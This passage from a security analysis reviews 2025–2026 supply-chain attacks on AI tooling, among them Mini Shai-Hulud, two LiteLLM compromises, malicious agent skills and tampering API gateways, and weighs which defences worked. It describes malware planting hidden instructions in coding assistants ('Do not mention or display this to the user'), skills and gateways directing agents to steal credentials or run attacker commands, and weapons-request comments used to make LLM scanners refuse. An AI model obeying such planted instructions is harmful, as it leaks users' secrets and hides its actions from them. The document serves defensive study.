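Tenable found the second form while studying a later version of the worm and its variants. This malware searched the user's home folder for the settings of specific AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, Cline and Aider. For Claude Code and Gemini, it added a command that runs when a session starts and left the user's existing ones in place, so everything kept working. A change in the home folder can affect every project the developer opens, not only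 the infected ones.

For assistants that rely on instruction files, the malware added a request to run it in the background, followed by "Do not mention or display this to the user". In Cursor, it set this text to apply to every conversation and file. Tenable writes as if the model would follow these instructions, but gives no success rate, and the refusals in the Nx attack are a reason to doubt this. The session-start command is more dependable because the model cannot refuse it.

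Some of the malware also exploited language models' refusals. Tenable found one copy wrapped in a long comment containing requests for help with nuclear, biological and other weapons. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but a security scanner that uses a language model reads them, and the model may refuse to analyze the file. If the scanner treats a refusal as a clean result, the malware passes. Tenable advises security teams to treat a refusal as a warning and send the file to a scanner that doesn't use AI.

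Sonar calls Mini Shai-Hulud the first supply-chain attack in the wild designed to persist through AI coding tools. SANDWORM_MODE arguably did so earlier, since its tool server also stayed in the assistant's settings after the infected package was gone. Mini Shai-Hulud used a simpler method and reached many more packages.

The assistants gave the worm a place to hide and a way to spread. Deleting the infected package leaves the hook in place, so the malware returns with the next session and can steal the victim's new credentials. But the worm did not depend on AI for this. Armor and Crosley report that it also planted a VS Code task, an ordinary editor feature, which Crosley notes ran when someone opened the folder. Cleaning up only the AI settings would therefore not have removed the worm.

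Tenable recommends treating these settings as code, with a second person reviewing every change and an automated check comparing each file with an approved fingerprint. This should work well for files in a shared repository, but it is harder for files in a developer's home folder, which change often and which nobody else normally sees.

### Skills and browser extensions

A skill is a set of instructions that teaches an agent to do a particular task. Users install skills from public registries much as programmers install packages, and attackers have copied tricks used against package registries. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel. The attackers cloned existing skills under similar names and left them harmless until they had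 a good number of installs. Then they added instructions telling agents to collect and send out passwords, keys and cloud credentials.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs by August 2026. That is the number of installs, not people, and some presumably date from before the skills turned malicious. Zenity could not say how many people lost data. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but anyone who had already installed one has to delete it by hand.

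The assistant matters more here than in the earlier cases because a malicious skill can consist of plain English and does no harm until an agent reads it and acts on it. A scanner that looks for malicious code may therefore find none. However, about 30% of the skills that Zenity considered dangerous used Claude Code or OpenClaw to put ordinary malware on the machine.

When people use an assistant through a website, their browser is the client. A browser extension with permission to read and change that site's pages sees the conversation after the browser has decrypted it. It can copy the chat, add words to a question before the site sends it, or alter the answer on the screen. The assistant's provider may have no way to tell, because the altered question comes from the user's own browser and login. Extensions usually update themselves, so one that was safe when installed can become dangerous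 if its developer sells it or loses control of their developer account. The weakness is an old one, since the same permission would let an extension alter a bank's website, but people may type things into a chat that they would not put on any other page.

### Would malware need the assistant?

Malware that can rewrite an assistant's settings is already running with the user's permissions, so it can read the same files, copy the same keys and run the same commands without the assistant. Sceptics conclude that the assistant is just another program that malware can abuse once it is on the machine, and that the real failure was letting the malware in.

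Most of the evidence above supports them. In the Nx attack, ordinary code found far more secrets than the assistants did. SANDWORM_MODE could copy itself into new projects through Git, and Mini Shai-Hulud used a VS Code task. Strumpflohner advises Nx victims to check their shell start-up files for an added shutdown command. This is the same idea as a session-start hook, but much older. Goldberg, who argues that AI editors are dangerous, says this class of attack is not new.

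The objection is weaker where no malware was running beforehand. At Cline, the title of a bug report became a command only because a language model read it and had permission to act. Malicious skills made of plain instructions work the same way. In these cases the attacker gets in through the assistant, so removing the assistant, or its ability to run commands, would stop the attack. Cline removed its bug-sorting system and said that any replacement would have no command-line access.

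Detection is another partial exception. Malware could steal passwords without an assistant, but the theft might be harder to spot on a machine where an assistant runs commands and edits settings all day. CrowdStrike's two usable alerts out of 14 are some evidence for this, though the figure comes from one company studying one worm, and ordinary development tools caused part of the confusion.

The objection also assumes that the attacker wants to steal something. A thief who wants passwords can ignore the AI client, but someone who wants to change the advice a user receives, or the code an assistant writes, has to interfere with the assistant somewhere. On the user's machine, they could edit the assistant's files, or leave the files alone and alter the program while it runs. How much the client's weakness matters therefore depends partly on whether attackers want to change what AI systems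 say and do or only want the credentials stored beside them.

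## Do attackers change AI behaviour or only steal credentials?

Past attacks give some idea of what attackers want from AI software. If attackers nearly always steal, AI software has much the same problem as other software, which supports the view that ordinary security is enough. The case for special defences is stronger if attackers often change what AI systems say or do.

The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM is a useful test because the attackers got their code into an AI gateway. They could have tried to rewrite the conversations passing through it, or just stolen passwords as they would from any other program.

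### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner made by Aqua Security. According to the company's *Update* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in late February and took a powerful access token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw. Trivy's developers replaced their credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP used the access that remained.

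TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy and tampered with an add-on that many projects use to run Trivy in their release pipelines. Each version of the add-on has a label that points to a copy of the code, and the attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels to malicious copies. Projects that referred to a version by its label then ran the attackers' code without having changed anything, but those that had pinned the code's hash did not. The real scan still ran after the malware, so users saw the output they expected.

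LiteLLM used Trivy to check its own software before release. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that let the attackers move from Trivy to LiteLLM: LiteLLM had not pinned its version of Trivy, all the steps in its pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that more than 230 secrets were accessible to the scanning job, which needed hardly any of them.

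This is the most likely route, but nobody has confirmed every step. Boost Security looked at a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March and found only a clean version of Trivy. The malicious version may have run in a build outside the sample or on a developer's own machine.

### The two malicious versions

The attackers uploaded litellm 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The malware was in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway, so it ran only when a program loaded that part of the package. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which added the .pth file that launched the malware whenever Python started.

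That second upload suggests the attackers wanted credentials. Many of the machines that the .pth file added carried no AI conversations, and some had LiteLLM only because another package depended on it, but they were still worth attacking for their stored passwords and keys.

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more convincing, partly because PyPI runs the registry and partly because its duration and download count are consistent with each other. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 installs of all versions combined, and PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs took whatever version was newest.

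The official Docker image of LiteLLM's gateway, a ready-made package that many organisations run on their servers, was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies. The company's hosted service was also unaffected. As a result, many of the gateways where an attacker could have altered conversations never ran the malware.

The attackers also took over the GitHub account of the chief executive of BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM. Boost Security found that they used it to close a public warning about the malware, change the descriptions of 15 repositories to "teampcp owns BerriAI", and make 70 private repositories public in just over three minutes. Dholakia and Jaff report that nobody pushed malicious code to LiteLLM's main codebase. The attackers seem to have used the account to hide the theft and boast about it.

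### What they took, and from whom

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cites an analysis by the security company CloudSEK that found the LiteLLM attack had harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. This probably overstates LiteLLM's role. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 95% of them first appeared in the stolen data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM packages came out. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the attackers built a malicious version of the Trivy scanner. Most of the exposure therefore came from Trivy, which is not AI software.

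SOCRadar also warns that these organisations' files appear in the data, but nobody has confirmed that all of them are victims. Its breakdown of the credentials gives a rough idea of how much AI mattered. Private keys appeared for 481 organisations, Amazon cloud keys for 321 and OpenAI keys for 157. The malware looked for model providers' keys, but it took them along with other credentials.

Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026 and charged them with a combined 14 offences. At the press conference, transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), police estimated that the group's malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over half a million credentials. They put the cleanup cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures cover the group's whole campaign, and the charges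 are still allegations.

The evidence about motive points mostly to money. Vicens reports in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* that some of the businesses later faced extortion. SOCRadar saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign. In May, TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever could carry out the largest supply-chain attack with its worm, and said it would buy any useful access the contestants obtained.

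However, the younger suspect told KrebsOnSecurity that he had earned only about $20,000, that money was never the point, and that he had stopped before the LiteLLM attack. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reports that one of his charges concerns proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security who followed the group, thinks its motives mixed money, disruption, attention and ideology.

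### Two earlier attacks

Attackers had reached widely used AI packages before, with similar results. In December 2022, a fake torchtriton package installed with PyTorch's test version collected details of the machine, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out disguised as web address lookups. Someone claiming to be the package's author said it was security research and apologised.

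In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognising objects in images. They put commands in the name of a code branch, and the project's automated workflow mistakenly ran them, which let the attackers add malicious code to official releases. Days later they published more bad versions with a stolen PyPI token. The code used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. AI developers are attractive targets for miners because they often have powerful processors, and mining did not require changing the models' outputs.

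### The main incidents by result

The table adds the cases from the previous section. "Theft" includes stealing computing power, and "tampering" means the attackers tried to change what an AI system said or did.

| Incident | Result | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test version, 2022 | Theft | Copied files and login keys |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Theft | Mined cryptocurrency |
| Fake Cursor packages, 2025 | Theft | Took logins and altered the editor so that it would run their code |
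| Amazon Q, 2025 | Tampering | Added a prompt to delete files and cloud resources, which never ran |
| Nx, 2025 | Theft | Took credentials, partly by asking unaltered assistants to find them |
| Cline, 2026 | Neither | Installed an AI agent without permission |
| SANDWORM_MODE, 2026 | Both | Took credentials and added a tool server that told assistants to hand over more |
| Trivy and LiteLLM, 2026 | Theft | Took credentials and installed a backdoor |
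| Mini Shai-Hulud, 2026 | Both | Took credentials, and in later variants told assistants to run the malware |
| Malicious skills, 2026 | Both | Told agents to collect passwords and send them out |

Some of these labels are debatable. In the Nx attack, for example, the malware made assistants do something their users had not asked for, which is close to tampering. The attack counts as theft here because the malware sent prompts to unaltered assistants, as any other program could.

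In all three cases marked "both", the attackers changed the AI's behaviour in order to steal. Amazon Q is the only case where they had a different aim, which was to make the assistant destroy things. None of the ten cases involved a known attempt to give users bad advice, slant an assistant's opinions or plant weaknesses in the code it wrote. These harms would most clearly set AI software apart from other software, but so far they have appeared in experiments rather than in these attacks.

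Attackers also hijacked an AI tool during the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It is unclear whether they altered the tool or misused the access it already had, so the case isn't evidence for either answer.

### What security advisories add

Ten incidents are a small sample, and people remember the dramatic ones. Security advisories, which are public notices of software flaws, offer a broader sample. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models and found 295, covering 133 packages. They excluded packages that had little to do with language models, then randomly selected 100 advisories and labelled them by hand using a well-known list of ten risks. An advisory could have several labels.

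"Supply chain" was the most common label, with 44 advisories. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than it should have, had 20, prompt injection had 18, and data and model poisoning had seven. The researchers found that the underlying programming mistakes were familiar, such as running a user's input as a command, and found no new type specific to language models.

This supports the ordinary-security view, but only as a description of how the software breaks. The "supply chain" label covers risks from third-party components in general, so the 44 advisories that carry it can't be counted as 44 attacks. The label appeared most often with flaws that let outsiders run commands. Someone who can run commands on an AI server can steal its keys or rewrite its answers, so we can't tell from the flaw which an attacker would choose. None of the 100 advisories had the label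 "misinformation", but Shifat and colleagues caution that this may reflect what people report rather than what happens.

### Gateways that altered tool calls

The strongest evidence of tampering comes from the study of 428 gateways mentioned earlier, *Your Agent Is Mine*, by Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026). They bought access to 28 gateways through online shops, including some on the Chinese site Taobao, and found the other 400, which were free, in public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they ran a coding agent through each gateway in an isolated environment, carried out every tool call that came back and watched what happened.

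Nine gateways, about 2% of the total, injected malicious tool calls. One was paid and eight were free. The researchers also exposed planted credentials to the gateways as bait. Seventeen free gateways used a planted Amazon key, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet. Theft was therefore about twice as common as tampering, but tampering was still common enough to matter.

Two of the nine tried to avoid discovery, and a short test could easily have missed both. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. The other acted only on projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

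Wu and colleagues' test of 20 gateways, which found no injected content, does not contradict this. If 2% of gateways tamper with replies, a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of containing none that do. Even if 14% did, the chance would be about 5%. The two teams may also have tested quite different kinds of gateway. People who buy cheap access from strangers probably run a higher risk than those who use their employer's gateway.

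The altered tool calls still look more like a way into the developer's machine than an attempt to influence anyone. The gateways replaced the model's command with one the attacker controlled, or a package with the attacker's own. The most obvious use of that code is theft. But a gateway that can do this could also change the code an assistant writes, and users would be no better protected against that.

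### Does theft pay better?

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that stealing credentials is more profitable than changing AI behaviour. A cloud password is useful immediately, and a thief can sell it to someone who knows nothing about LiteLLM. To profit from changing an assistant's answers, an attacker usually has to know who uses it, what they use it for and which change would make money.

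Stealing credentials also takes less time than changing AI behaviour to influence people's decisions. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for two and a half hours, which was long enough to copy secrets from many machines. An attacker who wanted to influence decisions would probably need weeks of access and would risk being discovered each day. The backdoor could have given TeamPCP more time on some machines, but victims who learned of the theft had good reason to look for the backdoor.

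TeamPCP's choice of targets fits this explanation. Three days after the LiteLLM compromise, versions of Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, appeared on PyPI containing malware that also collected credentials. A group mainly interested in AI would have had little reason to attack Telnyx or Trivy.

The explanation is weaker for attackers who don't need to make money. Eriksen's account suggests that even TeamPCP cared about attention. A government might put great effort into changing the advice that officials in another country receive, and a company might want to sabotage a competitor's code. Most known cases involve criminals who attack thousands of strangers at once, so these cases are a poor guide to what attackers with other motives would do.

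### Or does tampering go unseen?

Attackers may change AI behaviour more often than anyone realises, because a wrong answer caused by tampering looks like an ordinary mistake. Theft, by contrast, leaves traces, such as data sent to an unfamiliar address, a stolen key found in someone else's possession, or a broker offering the files for sale.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 malicious changes to the model's replies. The crudest replaced the whole reply, while subtler ones added a command and rewrote the explanation to match. Without extra safeguards, the agents stopped none of the changes. A list of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed replies both helped, but neither fully solved the problem.

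Even credential theft can go unnoticed for a while. Trivy's users got normal scan results while the malware ran, and the malware in LiteLLM was discovered because of a bug that crashed machines. If malware that sends out thousands of files can escape notice until it crashes something, small changes to a few of an AI system's answers could go undetected for much longer.

But researchers are unlikely to have missed tampering in the packages in the table. They can read a malicious package's code once they have it, as several teams did with LiteLLM. Code that rewrote prompts or replies would have interested them at least as much as another password stealer, and they had good reason to report it. Any hidden tampering is more likely to be in attacks that nobody has discovered, or in code that a backdoor downloaded later. LiteLLM's malware installed a backdoor that checked for further programs to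 run, so reading the original package does not reveal everything that may have happened on every machine.

Hidden tampering is also more plausible at gateways, because customers cannot read the software on someone else's server and an operator can stay in place for months without breaking in. Two of the nine dishonest gateways that Liu and colleagues found were already hiding their behaviour, and the tests may have missed others that tamper only under conditions the tests did not include.

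Known attacks on packages mostly steal credentials, probably because theft pays better than changing AI behaviour. At gateways, undetected tampering could also be a substantial part of the explanation. The record so far mostly, but not entirely, supports the view that these attacks are an ordinary security problem.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A fair comparison requires searching equally hard for credential theft and altered AI behaviour. Liu and colleagues came close by offering each gateway something to steal and an agent to hijack. But a planted key reveals a theft only if the thief uses it, and an altered reply appears only if the test meets the attacker's conditions, so both counts are minimums. Researchers could repeat the test with longer sessions, more programming languages and tasks where an attacker could profit from bad advice. If they found far more tampering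 but about the same number of thefts, that would suggest people have been missing tampering.

Police seized 100 terabytes of data from one address in the TeamPCP investigation. The data could show what the backdoors went on to download and whether anyone in the group planned to alter AI systems. Any messages between attackers and their buyers would be especially useful, because they would show whether anyone was offering to pay for changes to an AI system's answers.

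The two explanations also predict different things as defences improve. If attackers steal credentials because it is profitable, credentials that expire within minutes should make theft less attractive and push some of them towards tampering. If tampering is already common but hidden, the number of known cases should rise once more people check their assistants' replies, even if stolen credentials remain just as valuable.

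## Do signing, provenance and delayed updates work?

If most attackers want credentials, as the known cases suggest, ordinary software controls should be able to stop them. Two cases from 2026 provide a test of this. LiteLLM and OpenAI each had a supply-chain compromise in March, tightened their controls, and had another later in the year.

### LiteLLM's second malicious release

LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after the March attack, as Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. It moved tests and security scans into isolated environments and releases into a separate repository, to make it harder for an attacker to reach the release credentials. It also replaced its long-lived PyPI token with trusted publishing and began signing its Docker images. Less than seven months later, on 21 October, the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

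Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake on 27 May. Someone at LiteLLM, where they both work, put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents that propose changes to code. The company soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

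An attacker used it on 10 October to enter the platform. The agents needed GitHub access to propose changes, and LiteLLM had given them a token belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub organisation, although a separate account that could only propose changes would have been enough. The owner's token gave the attacker control of every repository. GitHub did not ask for a second factor again before sensitive changes, because it issues that kind of token after two-factor login.

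The attacker then ran workflows on temporary branches to steal tokens from two engineers and deleted the records of those runs minutes later. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker also got into several other internal systems and looked mainly for keys to model providers.

The attacker then tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a look-alike, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". The repository's approval rules blocked this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. Publishing a release normally also required approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule so that it could release more often, and any one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step.

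The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives most of the times for that day:

| 21 October, UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the rules and redirects the pipeline |
| 11:39–11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| 11:53–11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
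| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker images |

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Like version 1.82.8 in March, the package ran whenever Python started and stole credentials. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense, so this was another theft, though one aimed at access to AI. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

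### Why the March improvements failed

LiteLLM had designed its new controls to keep outsiders away from the pipeline, but the attacker now had an insider's authority. Although there was no PyPI token to steal, the attacker could publish without one because PyPI accepts any upload from the authorized pipeline. Signing didn't help because the pipeline signed the malicious release too.

The company's first incident report said that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls". This overstates their independence, because one token could switch off most of them. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the approval rule even if LiteLLM hadn't relaxed it. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave less conspicuous records. Keeping the stricter rule might therefore have made the attack easier to notice, but probably wouldn't have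 prevented it.

Revoking the master key in May would have prevented the incident, and giving the agents a token with fewer permissions probably would have too. Neither measure is new or specific to AI, although the experimental agent platform created the need for the token.

Comparing the finished October package with the genuine source should still have exposed the added code, because the package came from the look-alike repository. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, which Mozilla.ai published after the March attack, warns of increased risk when source code and distributed packages don't match. A provenance record might also have exposed the added code, but only if the record named the repository that supplied the code and the user's software required the genuine one. A record that named only the release repository would have looked correct.

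LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. It reports that it stopped using a stored key in November and now gets a short-lived one for each release. This prevents a thief from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but it would not have prevented the October release, because the hijacked pipeline could have obtained a short-lived key too. LiteLLM also revoked its tokens across internal systems and outside services, which addresses the cause more directly. Trail of Bits, a security company, has since reviewed LiteLLM's code for vulnerabilities, and the first resulting fixes came in late November.

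### OpenAI's two disclosures

OpenAI's first incident began with Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send web requests. On 31 March attackers published two malicious versions after hijacking the maintainer's npm account. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these versions installed a backdoor on Windows, Mac and Linux machines, and that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

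OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how a compromised version of Axios ran inside the workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and Codex. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies an app as OpenAI's and to the credentials for notarization, Apple's malware check for Mac apps. With both, an attacker could have made a fake ChatGPT app that a Mac would accept as genuine.

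OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, based on when the malware ran and when the job loaded the certificate. OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, stopped Apple from notarizing new apps signed with the old one, and gave users until 8 May to update. It also checked its published apps and found no unauthorised changes.

OpenAI names two causes. The workflow referred to an outside component by a floating tag instead of a hash. Attackers had exploited the same kind of movable label in Trivy's add-on. The workflow also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes an installer refuse package versions published too recently. Either gap can let in new code on the day it appears. Pinning the component to a hash might not have been enough on its own, because a pinned component can still download the newest version of another package when it runs.

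The second incident came in May, before OpenAI had finished closing these gaps, when Mini Shai-Hulud reached two employees' devices through the malicious TanStack packages. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the company was introducing the new settings in phases, and these two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download.

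The malware stole a limited set of credentials from source repositories that the two employees could access. Those repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's products on Windows, Mac, iOS and Android. OpenAI replaced the certificates and had to ask Mac users to update again, this time by 12 June. It again found no altered software, no malware signed with its certificates and no sign that anyone had misused the stolen credentials.

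OpenAI does not explain why signing certificates were in repositories that two employees' devices could access. In March the certificate had at least been in an automated job. Keeping certificates out of source repositories would have limited the damage in May, even on devices without the new settings.

The two incidents are good evidence that a minimum release age helps, and weaker evidence that OpenAI's clients were safe. The attackers wanted credentials from thousands of machines and may not have realised how close they were to the apps OpenAI ships. A more patient attacker who reached the same signing workflow could have tried to alter an app before it was signed, as the 3CX attackers did.

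### Malicious packages with valid provenance

After the Axios attack, OpenAI also introduced software to check the provenance of new packages. The check might not have stopped the TanStack packages. OpenAI doesn't say whether those packages had valid provenance, but they probably did, because the attackers published them with a token from TanStack's own release job.

On 1 June, attackers published more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's name on npm, all containing a worm that stole credentials. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how they used a maintainer's compromised account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches of the project. The workflow obtained genuine publishing tokens. The packages had valid provenance, and npm accepted them. The rules protecting the project's main branch didn't apply because the attackers didn't touch that branch.

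In August, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reported ten more malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance. The next month, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the same problem in another package. None of these projects is an AI product, which supports the view that AI software shares this weakness with other software.

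Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains that provenance identifies where a package was built, but not whether anyone authorised the build. The post recommends an optional npm setting that accepts releases only from a named GitHub environment. If the project also restricts that environment to its release branch, a workflow on a temporary branch can't publish. This should have blocked the Red Hat attack, but not necessarily the one on LiteLLM, where the attacker had owner access and could change the GitHub settings.

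npm has also changed its defaults. According to npm, trusted-publishing settings created since 3 September 2026 allow staged publishing by default, and the project has to choose whether to permit direct publishing as well. Staging holds a new version back until a maintainer approves it, which puts a person between the pipeline and the public. Older settings continue to work as before, so the projects that already relied on trusted publishing get this protection only if they ask for it.

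Trusted publishing also had a flaw, because npm identified a project's repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number. If a project abandoned a repository name on GitHub but left the npm setting in place, anyone who claimed that name could publish new versions of the package without stealing a password or token. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes SlugFest, the research in which the security company Bloom Security found the flaw.

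Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that were exposed to hijacking, a count of vulnerable packages rather than actual hijackings, with more than 10 million downloads between them. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after the report. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that unvalidated publishing arrangements now expire after 48 hours.

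Trusted publishing is still useful because it removes the kind of long-lived token that attackers used against LiteLLM in March. GitHub adds that when a project that normally uses trusted publishing releases a version without it, people know to investigate. The blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that trusted publishing would not have stopped the Axios attack, because the attacker was acting as the real maintainer. That is right if the attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account. An attacker with only the npm account would have had to bypass the pipeline or change the package's settings, and either might have attracted attention.

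### Which controls would have helped

The table below compares seven controls against five attacks. Users can apply the controls in the first four rows, developers can apply the next two, and either can keep a bill of materials. "Stopped" assumes that the control was in place and working.

| Control | LiteLLM, March | Axios | TanStack | LiteLLM, October | Fake Cursor packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
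| Seven-day delay | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped on PyPI only | No help |
| Pinned hashes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | No help |
| Comparing the package with its official source | Stopped | Probably stopped | Probably stopped | Stopped | No help |
| Checking that the official pipeline published it | Stopped | Uncertain | No help | No help | No help |
| Trusted publishing | Limited | Limited | No help | No help | No help |
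| Replacing every exposed credential | Stopped | No help | No help | Stopped | No help |
| Bill of materials | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited | No help |

A pinned hash protects people only until they update the pin. Someone who updated to the newest version on the day of an attack would have recorded the malicious version's hash. Checking whether releases came from the project's pipeline would have exposed the March versions of LiteLLM, because the attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI. For Axios, this check would have helped only if earlier releases had provenance, since otherwise its absence would have seemed normal.

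Trusted publishing is rated only "limited" against the March attack because LiteLLM ran its security scanner in the same environment as its release credentials. Malware in that environment might have captured a short-lived token while the pipeline was using it, as happened at TanStack. Combining trusted publishing with separate environments for scanning and release would have been much more effective.

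Comparing packages with their source works well, but few users do it. It is easier when a package contains readable source code, as most Python packages do. LiteLLM is moving parts of its gateway to Rust. Users will receive those parts in compiled form, so checking them will require a reproducible build. The comparison fails when the malicious code is in the official source, as it was for Amazon Q.

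Signing, provenance and delayed updates did not stop the fake Cursor packages because developers chose to install them. There was no genuine version to compare them with, and they stayed on npm for months.

The row on exposed credentials may be the most useful for developers of AI software. Trivy's developers replaced their credentials but missed some, which led to the March attack on LiteLLM. Cline deleted the wrong token. LiteLLM identified the right keys but left one active for more than four months. In all three cases, the developers knew about the exposure, and attackers later used credentials they had left active. A team would catch this mistake by testing whether each old credential still works.

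Known controls would therefore have stopped most of these attacks, as the ordinary-security view predicts, but the simplest ones worked best. Signatures and provenance did little against attackers who had taken over the official pipeline, which happened repeatedly in 2026.

### What a seven-day delay gains

A minimum release age works because somebody often finds a malicious release before the waiting period ends. If the registry removes the release first, the user's installer never accepts it. The table shows how much of a seven-day delay remained when each of these releases disappeared:

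| Release | Time available | Delay remaining |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 (on PyPI) | 1 hour 44 minutes | 6 days 22 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | 6 days 21 hours |
| Nx, 2025 | 4 hours | 6 days 20 hours |
| Cline, 2026 | 8 hours | 6 days 16 hours |
| Fake Cursor package aiide-cur, 2025 | More than 2 months | None |

Even a one-day delay would have been enough for the first four. The longer delay allows for releases that take a few days to discover. But these are cases that people did discover, so they probably make a short delay look better than it is. Neither delay would have protected anyone from a backdoor that stayed hidden for months, such as the one in SolarWinds' software.

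The delay also applies only to installers that enforce it. The October attack affected several labels for LiteLLM's Docker images, including "latest" and "main-stable". An organisation that downloaded images by those labels could have received a malicious image even if its Python installer waited a week. To avoid this, it would have needed to pin the image by hash or apply a similar delay to images.

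An installer can enforce a delay whether a person or an AI agent requests the package. Bloom, which sells security products, estimates from its customers' data that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's. If these figures are even roughly right, people can't review each package before it runs. A fixed delay doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, as long as the agent can't change the setting.

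Malware can still be found if everyone delays updates, because security companies examine new packages without waiting for customers to install them. Machluf reported the October release less than half an hour after it appeared, and GitHub scans every new version on npm. But some discoveries do depend on early installation. McMahon discovered the March attack on LiteLLM because a fresh installation crashed, and a week's delay would have prevented that. Losing such discoveries would matter more for malware that scanners can't recognise and that does nothing until it reaches a particular victim.

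Attackers can also adapt by programming malware to stay inactive at first. SANDWORM_MODE already delayed most of its activity on developers' machines for two to four days. If seven-day update delays become common, an obvious response would be malware that stays inactive for eight days. Scanners would still have an extra week to check the code, and attackers would lose some of the quick thefts that make these attacks profitable.

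### What the delay costs

Delaying updates to keep malware out also delays urgent fixes. In April 2026, LiteLLM disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how its gateway checked keys that could let an attacker send commands to the gateway's database without logging in. Penligent, a security company, cites a finding by Sysdig, another security company, that targeted attacks began about 36 hours after the notice reached the main vulnerability feeds.

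Suppose the fix and the notice had come out together. A user whose installer waited seven days, or 168 hours, would have been exposed to known attacks for:

```
168 − 36 = 132 hours, or five and a half days
```

If the fix came out before the notice, the exposure shrinks by the length of that lead, and a lead of at least 132 hours eliminates it. LiteLLM published the fix first, so the actual exposure was somewhat less than 132 hours. A one-day delay would have avoided the exposure entirely, because 24 hours is less than 36.

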